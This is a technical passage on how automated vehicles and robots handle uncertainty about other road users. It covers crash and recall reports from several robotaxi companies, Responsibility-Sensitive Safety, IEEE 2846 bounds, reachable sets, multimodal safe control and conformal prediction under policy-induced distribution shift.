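Robots that can communicate have an easier solution, which is to share their plans. *Topology-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Coordination* (Zwanen, 2026) extends T-MPC so that a robot sends the others its planned path when it changes homotopy class, when the path has moved too far from the last one it sent, or when too much time has passed. In simulation, two robots swapping places communicated in 9.8% of planning cycles and three robots in 13.2%, and their trips took about as long as when they communicated in every cycle. Tests with physical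 robots produced no collisions.

Announcing only changes of homotopy class was not safe enough. This fits the limits of homotopy labels, which stay the same when a robot slows down sharply or moves far sideways but still passes on the same side.

### How the ego vehicle changes the probabilities

The 10% chance in the crossing example depends on what the ego vehicle does as well as on the other driver, but the example holds it fixed. In the yield-sign experiment by Broaddus and colleagues, where the automated car had right of way, the human driver crossed first in 4% of trials when the car never yielded and in 72% when it always did.

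If the other driver goes in 72% of encounters once the ego vehicle slows, waiting to see carries an expected penalty of 1 + 0.72 × 4 = 3.9 seconds, almost as much as always stopping. Never yielding reduces the chance that the other driver goes to 4%, but if the ego vehicle cannot stop for the drivers who still go, the expected penalty is about 40 seconds. So even a vehicle that can persuade nearly every driver to yield should keep the option of stopping, at least when the penalty for a crash is this large.

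Zheng and colleagues distinguish passive planners, which take the forecast as given, from active ones, which account for the ego vehicle's effect on the other agents. An active planner needs the probability of each outcome given each action the ego vehicle might take. Probabilities estimated from ordinary recordings can be far too optimistic, as the example of patient and hurried drivers showed.

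The ego vehicle can use this influence by signalling early. In the feedback model of two drivers, a lead of 0.05 seconds is enough to settle who goes first if the ego vehicle gains it 3 seconds ahead, but with 1 second left it needs 0.33 seconds. At 10 m/s, these leads are 0.5 m and 3.3 m. The model assumes that the other driver notices and responds to such a small change, so a real signal would have to be larger, but acting early should still help.

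The ego vehicle can show that it will yield by slowing early, which leaves it able to stop. If the other driver doesn't take the turn, the ego vehicle can usually still go, although both may hesitate first. It can show most convincingly that it will go by passing the last point where it can stop, but then it can't stop if the other driver has misunderstood. Holding a steady speed until shortly before that point is a safer signal.

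Other drivers can also take advantage of a vehicle that always yields, because once they know it will stop, their best response is always to go. With the delays above, a trip with 20 such crossings would take 28 seconds longer than an uninterrupted one if 10% of drivers went first, and 78 seconds longer if 72% did. The second figure could still be too low, because each driver in the experiment met that combination of right of way and program only once or twice and so had little chance to learn that the car would always give way.

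If a vehicle keeps every continuation feasible, anyone willing to take the risk can force it to stop, and this is hard to prevent entirely. When the vehicle has priority, it can at least avoid inviting another driver to turn first by holding its speed for as long as it can still stop comfortably. Holding its speed longer would discourage more drivers, but the vehicle would have to brake hard for those who turned anyway, and excessive braking has led to recalls.

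## What crash and recall reports show

Several companies that run automated cars on American roads have had to explain crashes in which the car wrongly predicted another road user's behaviour. Their explanations appear in crash reports and in recall notices sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The recalls discussed here concern software, which the company had often updated before filing the notice.

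### A bus that kept going

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, was about to turn right from the right-hand side of a wide lane. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked it, so it had to move left within the lane, into the path of a city bus. *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (Shepardson, 2016) reports that Google told the state regulator that the car and its test driver both "believed the bus would slow or allow" the car to continue. Three seconds later, the car hit the side of the bus.

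Pritchard (2016), in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, reported that the car was moving at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph. No one was injured. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, told Pritchard that the car had seen and tracked the bus, and had started to pull out because "we thought the bus was going to slow down". By his account, the car detected the bus correctly but wrongly predicted what it would do. The test driver made the same mistake, so people can make this error too.

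When the car moved out, either vehicle could probably still have gone first. At 15 mph, a bus covers about 20 m in three seconds and needs about 15 m to stop at the comfort limit of 1.47 m/s² used earlier. The bus driver could therefore have let the car in, but only by braking almost at once. The car had much more time to change its plan, because at 2 mph it could stop within about 30 cm. Its left front corner hit the right side of the bus, so the front of the bus must already have passed that corner. Neither account explains why the car kept moving.

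Google then changed its software to treat buses as less likely to yield. Business Insider India quotes a monthly report in which the company extended the change to other large vehicles. This improves the software's initial estimate of whether a vehicle will yield when the type of vehicle predicts how its driver will behave. The change would not by itself make the car stop if a bus predicted to yield kept coming.

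### A car that stopped

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi made the opposite mistake in Las Vegas. It was in the right-hand lane of an eastbound road when a passenger car began what looked like a left turn across the eastbound lanes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the report Zoox sent to the regulator, states that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it expected the car to continue. Instead, the car stopped to let the robotaxi through. The car stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it (Carrier Management, 2025). No one was injured.

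Slowing down was useful whether the car continued or stopped. Steering right helped only if the car continued, because it moved the robotaxi towards the place where the car would otherwise stop. By steering right, the robotaxi started to act on one outcome while the other was still possible.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would enter the robotaxi's lane. The fault could occur when a Zoox vehicle was going over 40 mph and another vehicle crept out of a driveway at right angles to the road, then stopped. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including test cars with drivers.

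Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later, its simulations indicated that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed service in areas with lower speeds. It installed new software on the whole fleet on 16 and 17 April. The notice describes the remedy only as a software update that addresses the issue, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zoox changed the forecast, the planner or both.

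The speed condition probably reflects braking distance. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 32 m to stop from 40 mph but only 12 m from 25 mph, so a slower robotaxi is more likely to recover from the same wrong forecast. The copy of the crash report lists a speed of 11 mph. If that was the speed at impact, the robotaxi needed only about 2.4 m more to stop at the same braking rate. At 40 mph it would cover that distance in 0.14 seconds, so a very small delay in preparing for the other outcome could have caused the crash.

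An earlier crash shows that even stopping can be the wrong choice. In June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, another robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes an oncoming vehicle doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's system predicted that the vehicle would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard. The vehicle instead went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Cruise wrote that the system had to choose between "two different risk scenarios". By then it may have had no action safe in both scenarios, and the best time to allow for both was before it entered the junction.

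### Avride's "high confidence"

Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August, covers 223 vehicles. The cars could veer, merge or otherwise move into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving enough room. A human operator was on board to take over if necessary, but might have too little warning to do so. Avride attributes the problem to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system may make inaccurate sideways moves "with high confidence".

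Avride does not say that its system mispredicted other drivers, although its explanation sounds like Zoox's. The system could have had high confidence that the lane was empty, that a car in it was further away than it was, or that the other driver would make room. Only the last would be a mistake about how the two vehicles would resolve a conflict.

The federal investigation that preceded the recall doesn't settle the question. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the summary its defects office wrote to open the case on 6 May, lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin and one alleged minor injury. Investigators watched videos of each crash and saw Avride cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the way. NHTSA wrote that this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Assertiveness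 could explain a forced lane change, where the other driver might yield, but not a collision with a stationary object, so at least some of the crashes need another explanation.

Avride's remedy also fits several possible causes. Three updates, which it finished installing on 27 April, limited sideways moves and prevented lane changes when the system identified a possible conflict. They restrict what the car may do, so they can help even if the forecast remains poor. But if the forecast wrongly predicts that the other driver will make room, the system may not identify a conflict. A later update warns the operator of a possible collision.

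### Motion that was simply hard to predict

A system can make a wrong prediction for reasons other than choosing the wrong one of two plausible outcomes. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving along the center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

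Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, states that the software may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The pickup went wherever the tow truck pulled it, so adding "yields" and "goes" modes to the forecast would not have helped. The system needed a better model of how a vehicle moves when it points one way and travels another. The second crash shows that cars running the same software can repeat a mistake before the company can correct it.

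Cruise reported a similar problem with a bus made of two linked sections. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its car first saw both sections, but the rear one then hid the front one. The system wrongly calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and would pull the rear with it, when the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus from behind. This filing explains the error step by step, which few of the others do. The main fault was that the software kept relying on a part of the bus it could no longer see, though the bus could indeed have either continued or slowed.

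### The cost of guarding too strongly

Zoox had filed another recall in March 2025, a few weeks before the Las Vegas crash, because its cars braked unnecessarily hard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously" in some cases and "incorrectly anticipated a collision" in others. Investigators analysed the hard-braking events and concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

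Zoox describes two of the crashes in its chronology. In Las Vegas, a test car braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test car and moved from the car's left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the back of the car.

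Hard braking can avoid one conflict and create another. A planner that accounts only for the cyclist beside the car will treat stopping as safe, whatever is behind. To compare the two risks, it also needs to predict whether the road user behind can stop. Braking early and gently gives that person more time. Guarding against an unlikely outcome adds little risk only if the ego vehicle can do it without a sudden manoeuvre.

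In 2024, Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes: wrongly predicting the path of someone following closely, poorer sensor precision at close range, and responding wrongly to something ahead. It identifies eight collisions that may be related to the braking but doesn't divide them among the three causes. The remedy changed perception, prediction and planning, so it doesn't show which cause was most common either.

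### Why the fault inside the system stays hidden

Even when a company blames prediction, several different faults could have produced the same crash. Suppose the forecast for the car in the Zoox crash took one of these forms. The percentages are invented for illustration:

| Fault | Car continues | Car stops | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mode is missing | 100% | not in the forecast | the set of outcomes the model produces |
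| The mode has too little probability | 99.9% | 0.1% | the weights |
| The planner ignores the mode | 70% | 30% | the planner |

A robotaxi whose planner acts on the most likely outcome would slow and steer right in all three cases. Zoox's use of the word "confident" is evidence against the last row but doesn't distinguish the first from the second. Google's accounts don't include probabilities, so any of the three could apply to the bus.

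A single crash, like a single recording, also can't show that a forecast probability was wrong. Zoox called its prediction inaccurate and may have had further evidence for this from simulations it ran but didn't publish.

To find the fault, an engineer needs the forecasts the system produced in the seconds before the crash, including every predicted outcome and its probability, and the plans it compared. The engineer can add the missing outcome to the forecast, or raise its probability, and rerun the planner. If the car then avoids the crash, the forecast was at least part of the problem, but if it still crashes, the planner needs attention as well.

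### Counts without rates

The number of vehicles in a recall indicates how many had the affected software, but is little guide to how often it failed. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and Avride recalled 223, each close to the size of a small test fleet. The recall forms list the "estimated percentage with defect" as 100% because every car with the same software has the same fault, even if most never encounter the situation that triggers it.

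Crash counts are also hard to interpret without mileage. Avride's 16 crashes would be a rate of 32 per million miles if its cars had driven half a million miles, but 3.2 if they had driven five million. Neither the recall notice nor NHTSA's opening summary gives the distance. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* notes the company's statement that incidents have steadily declined relative to mileage, but the rate can't be calculated from that. The count is also uncertain, since according to Avride's notice, the investigation cited 21 incidents.

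Cruise's 2022 filing is one of the few that give the number of maneuvers as well as the number of crashes. It reports one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic, or about eight per million. Because this rate is based on a single crash, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 45 per million. Most of those turns presumably didn't involve a speeding car in a right-turn lane, so the rate doesn't show how often the system would fail when it met one. To estimate that, Cruise would also have had to count the similar encounters that ended safely.

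Crash and recall reports also leave out most harmless mistakes. If a robotaxi wrongly predicts that a car will yield, but the car's driver brakes in time, there may be nothing to report. NHTSA's crash-reporting order did not cover one of the four collisions in the Zoox braking investigation, and investigators learned of it by other means.

Companies write the notices themselves, sometimes while disputing that there was a defect. Zoox told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither braking problem was a defect. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a fuller version of its 2022 notice, that it filed because NHTSA suggested a recall as the way to inform the public. The number of recalls that mention prediction therefore depends partly on negotiations between companies and the regulator.

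### Recalls since May 2025

Zoox's notice of May 2025 appears to be the latest to name a wrong prediction of another driver as the cause. Its later recalls concern other faults. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers cars that could set off without continuing to detect a person lying beside them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers cars that crossed lane lines near junctions, for reasons including mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected route changes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers software that might not detect heavy smoke.

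Waymo has recalled vehicles over flooded roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and over driving at speed through freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The cause is blank on both forms. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

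The lack of newer notices that blame prediction is weak evidence that companies have solved the problem. Avride's recall might involve prediction, and a notice that leaves the cause blank doesn't rule it out. A recall also doesn't prove that the remedy worked. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software update the company made in November 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses. A year later, NHTSA was investigating whether that update had been effective, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

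## Proving safety against a range of behaviours

Better forecasts might have prevented some of the crashes above. An engineer can also try to prove that a vehicle will stay safe whatever the other driver does within a stated range, though the proof doesn't cover behaviour outside that range.

No safety proof for a moving car can cover everything other drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway can do nothing to stop one of them from driving into it, and that the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay parked. They therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause a crash and will be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

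### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its simplest rule sets the gap that a car must keep from the one ahead, using a formula derived from a worst case.

The front car, driving at *v*<sub>f</sub>, suddenly brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub>, the hardest braking that the model allows for. It stops after *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>). The rear car, driving at *v*<sub>r</sub>, takes *ρ* seconds to respond and may be accelerating at *a* during that time, so its speed rises to *v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*. It then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until it stops. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

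*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, and the rear car has *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b*<sub>min</sub> = 5 m/s². It travels 10.25 m before it brakes and 44.1 m while braking from 21 m/s, or about 54 m in all. The gap it needs depends on the assumption about the car ahead:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Front car's stopping distance | Gap needed |
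|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 14 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 34 m |
| No limit | 0 m | 54 m |

The last row treats every car ahead as if it were stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out would prevent normal traffic flow. An engineer might choose the first row after observing that drivers seldom brake harder than 5 m/s². But if the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a rear car 14 m behind hits it with a speed difference of about 13 m/s, even though the rear car followed the rule. A rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

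The proof works by induction. While the gap is safe, the rear car may drive in any way. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at up to *a* for *ρ* seconds, and must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves exactly enough room for this response, so no crash can happen before the gap is safe again, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for following distances with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), the distinctive feature of RSS is that collision avoidance follows as a theorem if a vehicle obeys the rules.

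The same gap is enough whether the front car brakes hard, brakes gently, hesitates or speeds up, so the following car needs no list of modes or probabilities. The calculation also stays small in heavy traffic. The following car works out a limit on its own acceleration for each nearby car and obeys the lowest, so ten cars give ten limits, whereas ten independent conflicts with two possible outcomes each would have 1,024 joint outcomes. This works only because the limits never contradict each other. A rule that required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead.

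### What the IEEE standards require

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on bounds of this kind. It lists the minimum assumptions that a developer must make about other road users in a set of common scenarios. Overview slides from IEEE (2022) give examples. When the ego vehicle follows another road user, the developer needs a maximum for how hard that road user might brake. When it drives beside one, the developer needs maximums for sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. At a junction, other road users "may violate or give up the right of way", so the developer has to allow for both orders of passing.

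The slides show these limits as symbols without values. The limits have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. One of the few values in regulation at the time came from Germany, which lets an automated lane-keeping system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

Some of the limits assume that other drivers will cooperate. For a vehicle behind the ego vehicle, the slides list a maximum response time and a minimum amount of braking. A driver who looks at a phone for longer than that response time falls outside the limits. Google's expectation that the bus would slow was a similar assumption, and any safety proof that relied on it would have failed when the bus kept going.

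The slides also collect measured walking speeds, which show why an average makes a poor bound. People crossing a junction illegally averaged 1.8 m/s in one source, with a maximum of 4.6 m/s. Suppose a pedestrian is 4 m from the path of a car that is 2 m wide and 5 m long. The car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 15 m from where their paths cross, so it will pass that point between 1.5 and 2 seconds from now. At the average speed, the pedestrian reaches the car's path after 2.2 seconds, when the car has gone. At the maximum speed, the pedestrian is across after 1.3 seconds, before the car arrives. At any speed between 2 and 4 m/s, they collide. A planner would miss these collisions if it checked only the average and maximum speeds, but would slow down if it guarded against every speed up to 4.6 m/s.

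IEEE 3321, a companion document from April 2025, helps developers choose reasonably foreseeable values for a given scenario, update them as the scene develops, and check the choice against the safety model's output (IEEE, 2025). IEEE 2846a-2025, an amendment to the main standard, adds scenarios and types of road user. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the approved draft went on sale in May 2026, with the formal edition due that summer. Waymo and Zoox are among the working group's eight voting companies.

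According to IEEE's page for the working group, prediction and perception errors are outside the scope of both IEEE 2846 and its amendment, and the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The scope of IEEE 3321 has no such exclusion, but it doesn't mention prediction errors either.

A wrong forecast does not affect a safety check that uses only the bounds. Before the Las Vegas crash, such a check would have allowed for the other car stopping, however confident the forecast was that it would continue. But a developer also has to decide which scenario applies and when to update the assumptions. If the developer uses the forecast for these decisions, for instance by dropping the junction scenario once the other car seems certain to continue, a prediction error can remove the protection the bounds were supposed to provide.

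### All the positions an agent could reach

A following distance is a single number, but a planner that has to cross other agents' paths or steer around them must account for where each agent could be at every moment. An agent's reachable set contains all the positions it could occupy at a given time under stated limits.

For a car that stays in its lane, two calculations give the ends of the set. Suppose car B is driving at 10 m/s, can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and never reverses. The table shows how far it could have travelled:

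| Time | Full braking | Full acceleration | Length of the set | Length if B obeys a 12 m/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 11 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 24 m | 14 m | 13 m |
| 3 s | 10 m | 39 m | 29 m | 25 m |
| 4 s | 10 m | 56 m | 46 m | 37 m |

The planner also has to add the length of the car. The set is four times as long at two seconds as at one, because the distance a car gains or loses by changing speed grows with the square of time.

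No simple formula gives the exact set for a car that can also steer, but software can approximate it in short steps. The software starts from all the positions, speeds and headings the car might have now, works out where they could lead after one step, and encloses the result in a simple shape, such as a polygon. It then repeats the process from that shape. The shape has to be slightly too large, because one that was too small could leave out a movement the car could make. The excess builds up from step to step, so the computed set can grow faster than the true one.

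A pedestrian who can run in any direction at 4.6 m/s has a reachable set with an area of about 270 m² after two seconds. With a few people nearby, these sets cover all the free space, and a planner that avoids them all runs into the freezing robot problem. For this reason, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, reject guarding against every permissible trajectory as overly conservative.

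Planners can shrink the sets by assuming that other agents obey traffic rules. The speed limit in the table removes 9 m after four seconds. A rule that B must yield removes far more, because B's set then ends before the conflict zone, but it also excludes the outcome in which B passes first. In the yield-sign experiment, people without right of way still crossed first in 45% of their encounters with the car that imitated human drivers.

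A planner can stop relying on a rule once an agent has broken it. This works well for speed limits, since the ego vehicle can measure another car's speed long before they meet, but badly for yielding. At 10 m/s, B can still brake in time when it is 10 m from the zone, so the ego vehicle can't be sure that B is breaking the rule until one second before B enters.

A verified fallback makes large reachable sets easier to plan with. In each planning cycle, the planner looks for a new plan that ends in a safe state, usually a standstill, and checks it against the reachable sets. If the plan passes, the car follows the first part of it. Otherwise, the car carries out the fallback verified in the previous cycle.

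Suppose the ego vehicle, 5 m long and driving at 10 m/s, is 30 m from a 4 m conflict zone, and B is 40 m from it on the other road. The ego vehicle can stop in 10 m. Leaving out response times, the planner's decisions develop like this:

| Ego vehicle's distance | What B has done | B's earliest arrival | Ego vehicle clears the zone after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | – | 3.1 s | 3.9 s | Continue, can still stop |
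| 20 m | Braked to 5 m/s | 3.7 s | 2.9 s | Go |
| 20 m | Held 10 m/s | 2.4 s | 2.9 s | Continue, can still stop |
| 10 m | Held 10 m/s | 1.7 s | 1.9 s | Stop |

The ego vehicle goes only when B can no longer arrive in time to cause a collision, even by accelerating as hard as the limits allow, so it never has to predict whether B will yield. The drawback is that it also stops for a driver who intended to yield but hadn't yet slowed down.

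### Safe control for several intentions

Pandya, Wei and Liu (2023), in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction*, guard against a shorter list of possibilities. Their robot shares a space with a person who may be walking to any of three places and whose movements vary somewhat at random. The controller calculates a safety index that rises as the two get closer or approach each other faster. For each possible destination, it works out which robot actions would keep the index from rising too quickly, with a margin of *k* standard deviations for the random variation. When the index signals danger, the robot takes the allowed action closest to the one it would otherwise have chosen.

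The margins have to satisfy

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≥ 1 − *ε*

where *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of destination *i*, *F*(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability that the variation stays within the margin, and *ε* is the failure rate that the designer accepts. With two equally likely destinations, guarding against only one of them with *k* = 3 gives at most 0.5 × 99.7%, or about 50%.

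Pandya and colleagues compared an earlier controller that guards against only the likeliest destination with two that guard against all of them. One of these uses the same margin for every destination. The other adjusts the margins to leave the robot as much freedom as the target allows. In one simulated test, the robot drove to goals of its own. In a harder one, it tried to follow the person. The robot was safe whenever it was at least 1 m away:

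| Controller | Safe time, own goals (target 99.7%) | Goals reached per run | Safe time, following (target 97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | 95.0% | 12.0 | 21.8% |
| Likeliest destination only | 99.7% | 11.3 | 90.9% |
| All destinations, equal margins | 99.8% | 9.9 | 98.1% |
| All destinations, adjusted margins | 99.7% | 10.7 | 97.3% |

The controllers performed about the same in the easy test, because the robot and the person seldom came close to each other. In the harder test, the controller that predicted a single destination for the person missed its safety target by a wide margin. In one run, the person had already turned towards another destination while the robot still estimated that the old one was more likely. By the time its estimate was correct, the robot could no longer keep its distance.

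The target applies to each moment rather than to a whole encounter, so at 97.3% the robot still spent about 0.7 seconds of an average 25-second run too close to the person. The adjusted margins also depend on accurate probabilities. If the designer accepts a 3% failure rate, the formula allows the controller to ignore a destination with a probability of 1%, provided that it guards against the others at about the 98% level. Equal margins avoid this weakness, but with them the robot reached nearly one fewer goal per run. Both controllers require the person's true destination to be on the list, which the simulation ensured. Pandya and colleagues have not tested the controllers with real people.

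### Error bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to set a bound on its next one. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti et al., 2026) describes the standard version, which needs a set of encounters that the forecaster didn't train on. With 99 encounters, an engineer measures the forecast error in each, ranks the errors from smallest to largest, and uses the 90th as the radius of a disc around each new prediction. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the radius and the agent ends up inside the disc. In general, for *n* past errors and an accepted miss rate *α*, the radius is the error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

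The method works for any forecaster and any distribution of errors, though a bad forecaster gets a large radius. It requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the old encounters and the new one would not change their joint probability. Independent encounters from one unchanging source meet this condition.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of encounters the engineer might have collected. With one particular set of 99, the true coverage is usually between 83% and 95%. A safety claim about an actual vehicle therefore needs a larger radius, chosen so that the coverage is at least 90% with high confidence.

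A disc has only one centre, so it can cover much more area than necessary when there are several possible outcomes. Suppose an agent is equally likely to finish near either of two points 4 m apart, and 90% of the agents that choose a point finish within 0.5 m of it. If the forecaster always predicts the first point, half of its errors are close to 4 m, so a disc that contains the agent 90% of the time needs a radius of about 4 m and covers about 50 m². Two discs with a radius of 0.5 m, one around each point, also contain the agent 90% of the time but cover only about 1.6 m² in total. The engineer can get these discs from the same procedure if the forecaster predicts both points and each error is measured from the nearest one.

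A forecaster that predicts the midpoint, where nobody goes, gets a conformal region that is a disc with a radius of about 2.3 m and an area of 17 m². This is smaller than the region for the forecaster that is right half the time, so a smaller conformal region does not always mean a better forecast.

Published tests on simulated data show the same pattern, but less strongly. Lützow and colleagues used simulated recordings of a vehicle at an intersection, where the errors three seconds ahead formed three clusters. At a 95% target, the best single ellipse had an average area of 5.64, compared with 2.79 for a union of three. A new method that optimised the three ellipses and their size together reached 2.76, but without a formal guarantee. At 0.2 seconds the errors formed one cluster, and splitting the region sometimes gave very poor results. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk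 Problem* (2026) uses a one-dimensional example with two clusters 4 units apart. Methods restricted to one unbroken interval needed widths of 4.7 to 4.8 for 80% coverage, while two separate intervals would have needed a combined width of about 2.1.

For whole paths on Argoverse 2, the union of regions in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) had a volume 16 orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single box with the same coverage. The region has 24 dimensions, so the reduction is only a factor of about five per dimension.

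If the forecaster misses a common outcome, the large radius still makes the planner cautious, but rare outcomes get no such protection. If only 5% of agents go to the second point, a disc with a radius of less than 0.6 m around the first already contains 90% of all agents, so the guarantee holds even though the disc never includes the second point. Covering that 5% requires a coverage target well above 95% or a separate calibration for each outcome.

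### When a new policy changes the errors

Calibration data come from encounters with an earlier version of the ego vehicle. If the engineer then uses the new error bound to change how the vehicle drives, other agents may respond differently, in which case the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of a slow car. Data from that situation are not exchangeable with data from one in which the car accelerates.

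How often a forecast is right can depend heavily on how the automated car is programmed. In the yield-sign experiment, the automated car had right of way. A forecast that the human driver would always wait would have met a 90% target when the car was programmed never to yield, but would have been right only 28% of the time when it was programmed always to yield.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured the effect in simulations with two and three vehicles crossing each other's paths. They first calibrated with an ego planner that ignored forecast errors, then added the resulting margin to the planner. They compared this with repeating the calibration after each change, with and without retraining the forecaster. A miss means that a vehicle left its predicted region, and a run succeeded if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collided:

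| | One calibration | Repeated calibration | Repeated, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles: misses (15% allowed) | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Two vehicles: collisions | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Two vehicles: success | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles: misses (10% allowed) | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles: collisions | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Three vehicles: success | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

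After a single calibration, the margin was much too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all of which now used margins, it was far too small. Repeating the calibration brought the miss rates closer to their targets, but without retraining, the three-vehicle rate remained slightly too high. In that case, the regions also started changing again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, so the process had not really settled.

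Repeated calibration makes no promise about the rounds before it settles. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin that is meant to keep each round safe. They assume a limit *β* on how far other agents' paths can shift for a given change in the ego plan, and set the next radius to

*r*<sub>new</sub> = *q* + *β* × (largest change in the ego vehicle's controls)

where *q* is the radius from the latest calibration. The new plan depends on the new radius, so they have to solve for both together. When the latest radius is smaller than the one in use, their simplified solution is a weighted average, (*q* + *κr*)/(1 + *κ*), where *κ* measures how strongly a change in the radius affects the other agents. In a test with quadcopters, *κ* was 0.6, the starting radius was 8 m and the first calibration gave 1.31 m. The next radius was therefore 3.82 m, and after five rounds it was down to about 1 m.

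In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the target was to keep 90% of pedestrian paths inside the region. With one calibration and no update, the share inside fell to nearly zero. With recalibration but no extra margin, it also fell to nearly zero in early rounds but recovered later. With both recalibration and the margin, it stayed at the target throughout. These figures are not collision rates, because the simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car and the forecaster was built to ignore this. In the quadcopter test, where the other aircraft had learned to avoid all others and changed their behaviour little, no method had a collision.

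The assumed limit *β* is a problem exactly when a scene has several outcomes. It requires that a small change in the ego plan cause only a proportionate change in what others do. In the feedback model of two drivers, a small difference in timing grows about twentyfold in three seconds, so the extra margin would have to be very large. If a driver makes an all-or-nothing choice between going and waiting, no finite limit exists. Binny and Dixit's proof that their process settles has a similar condition, which they justify by assuming that nothing switches abruptly.

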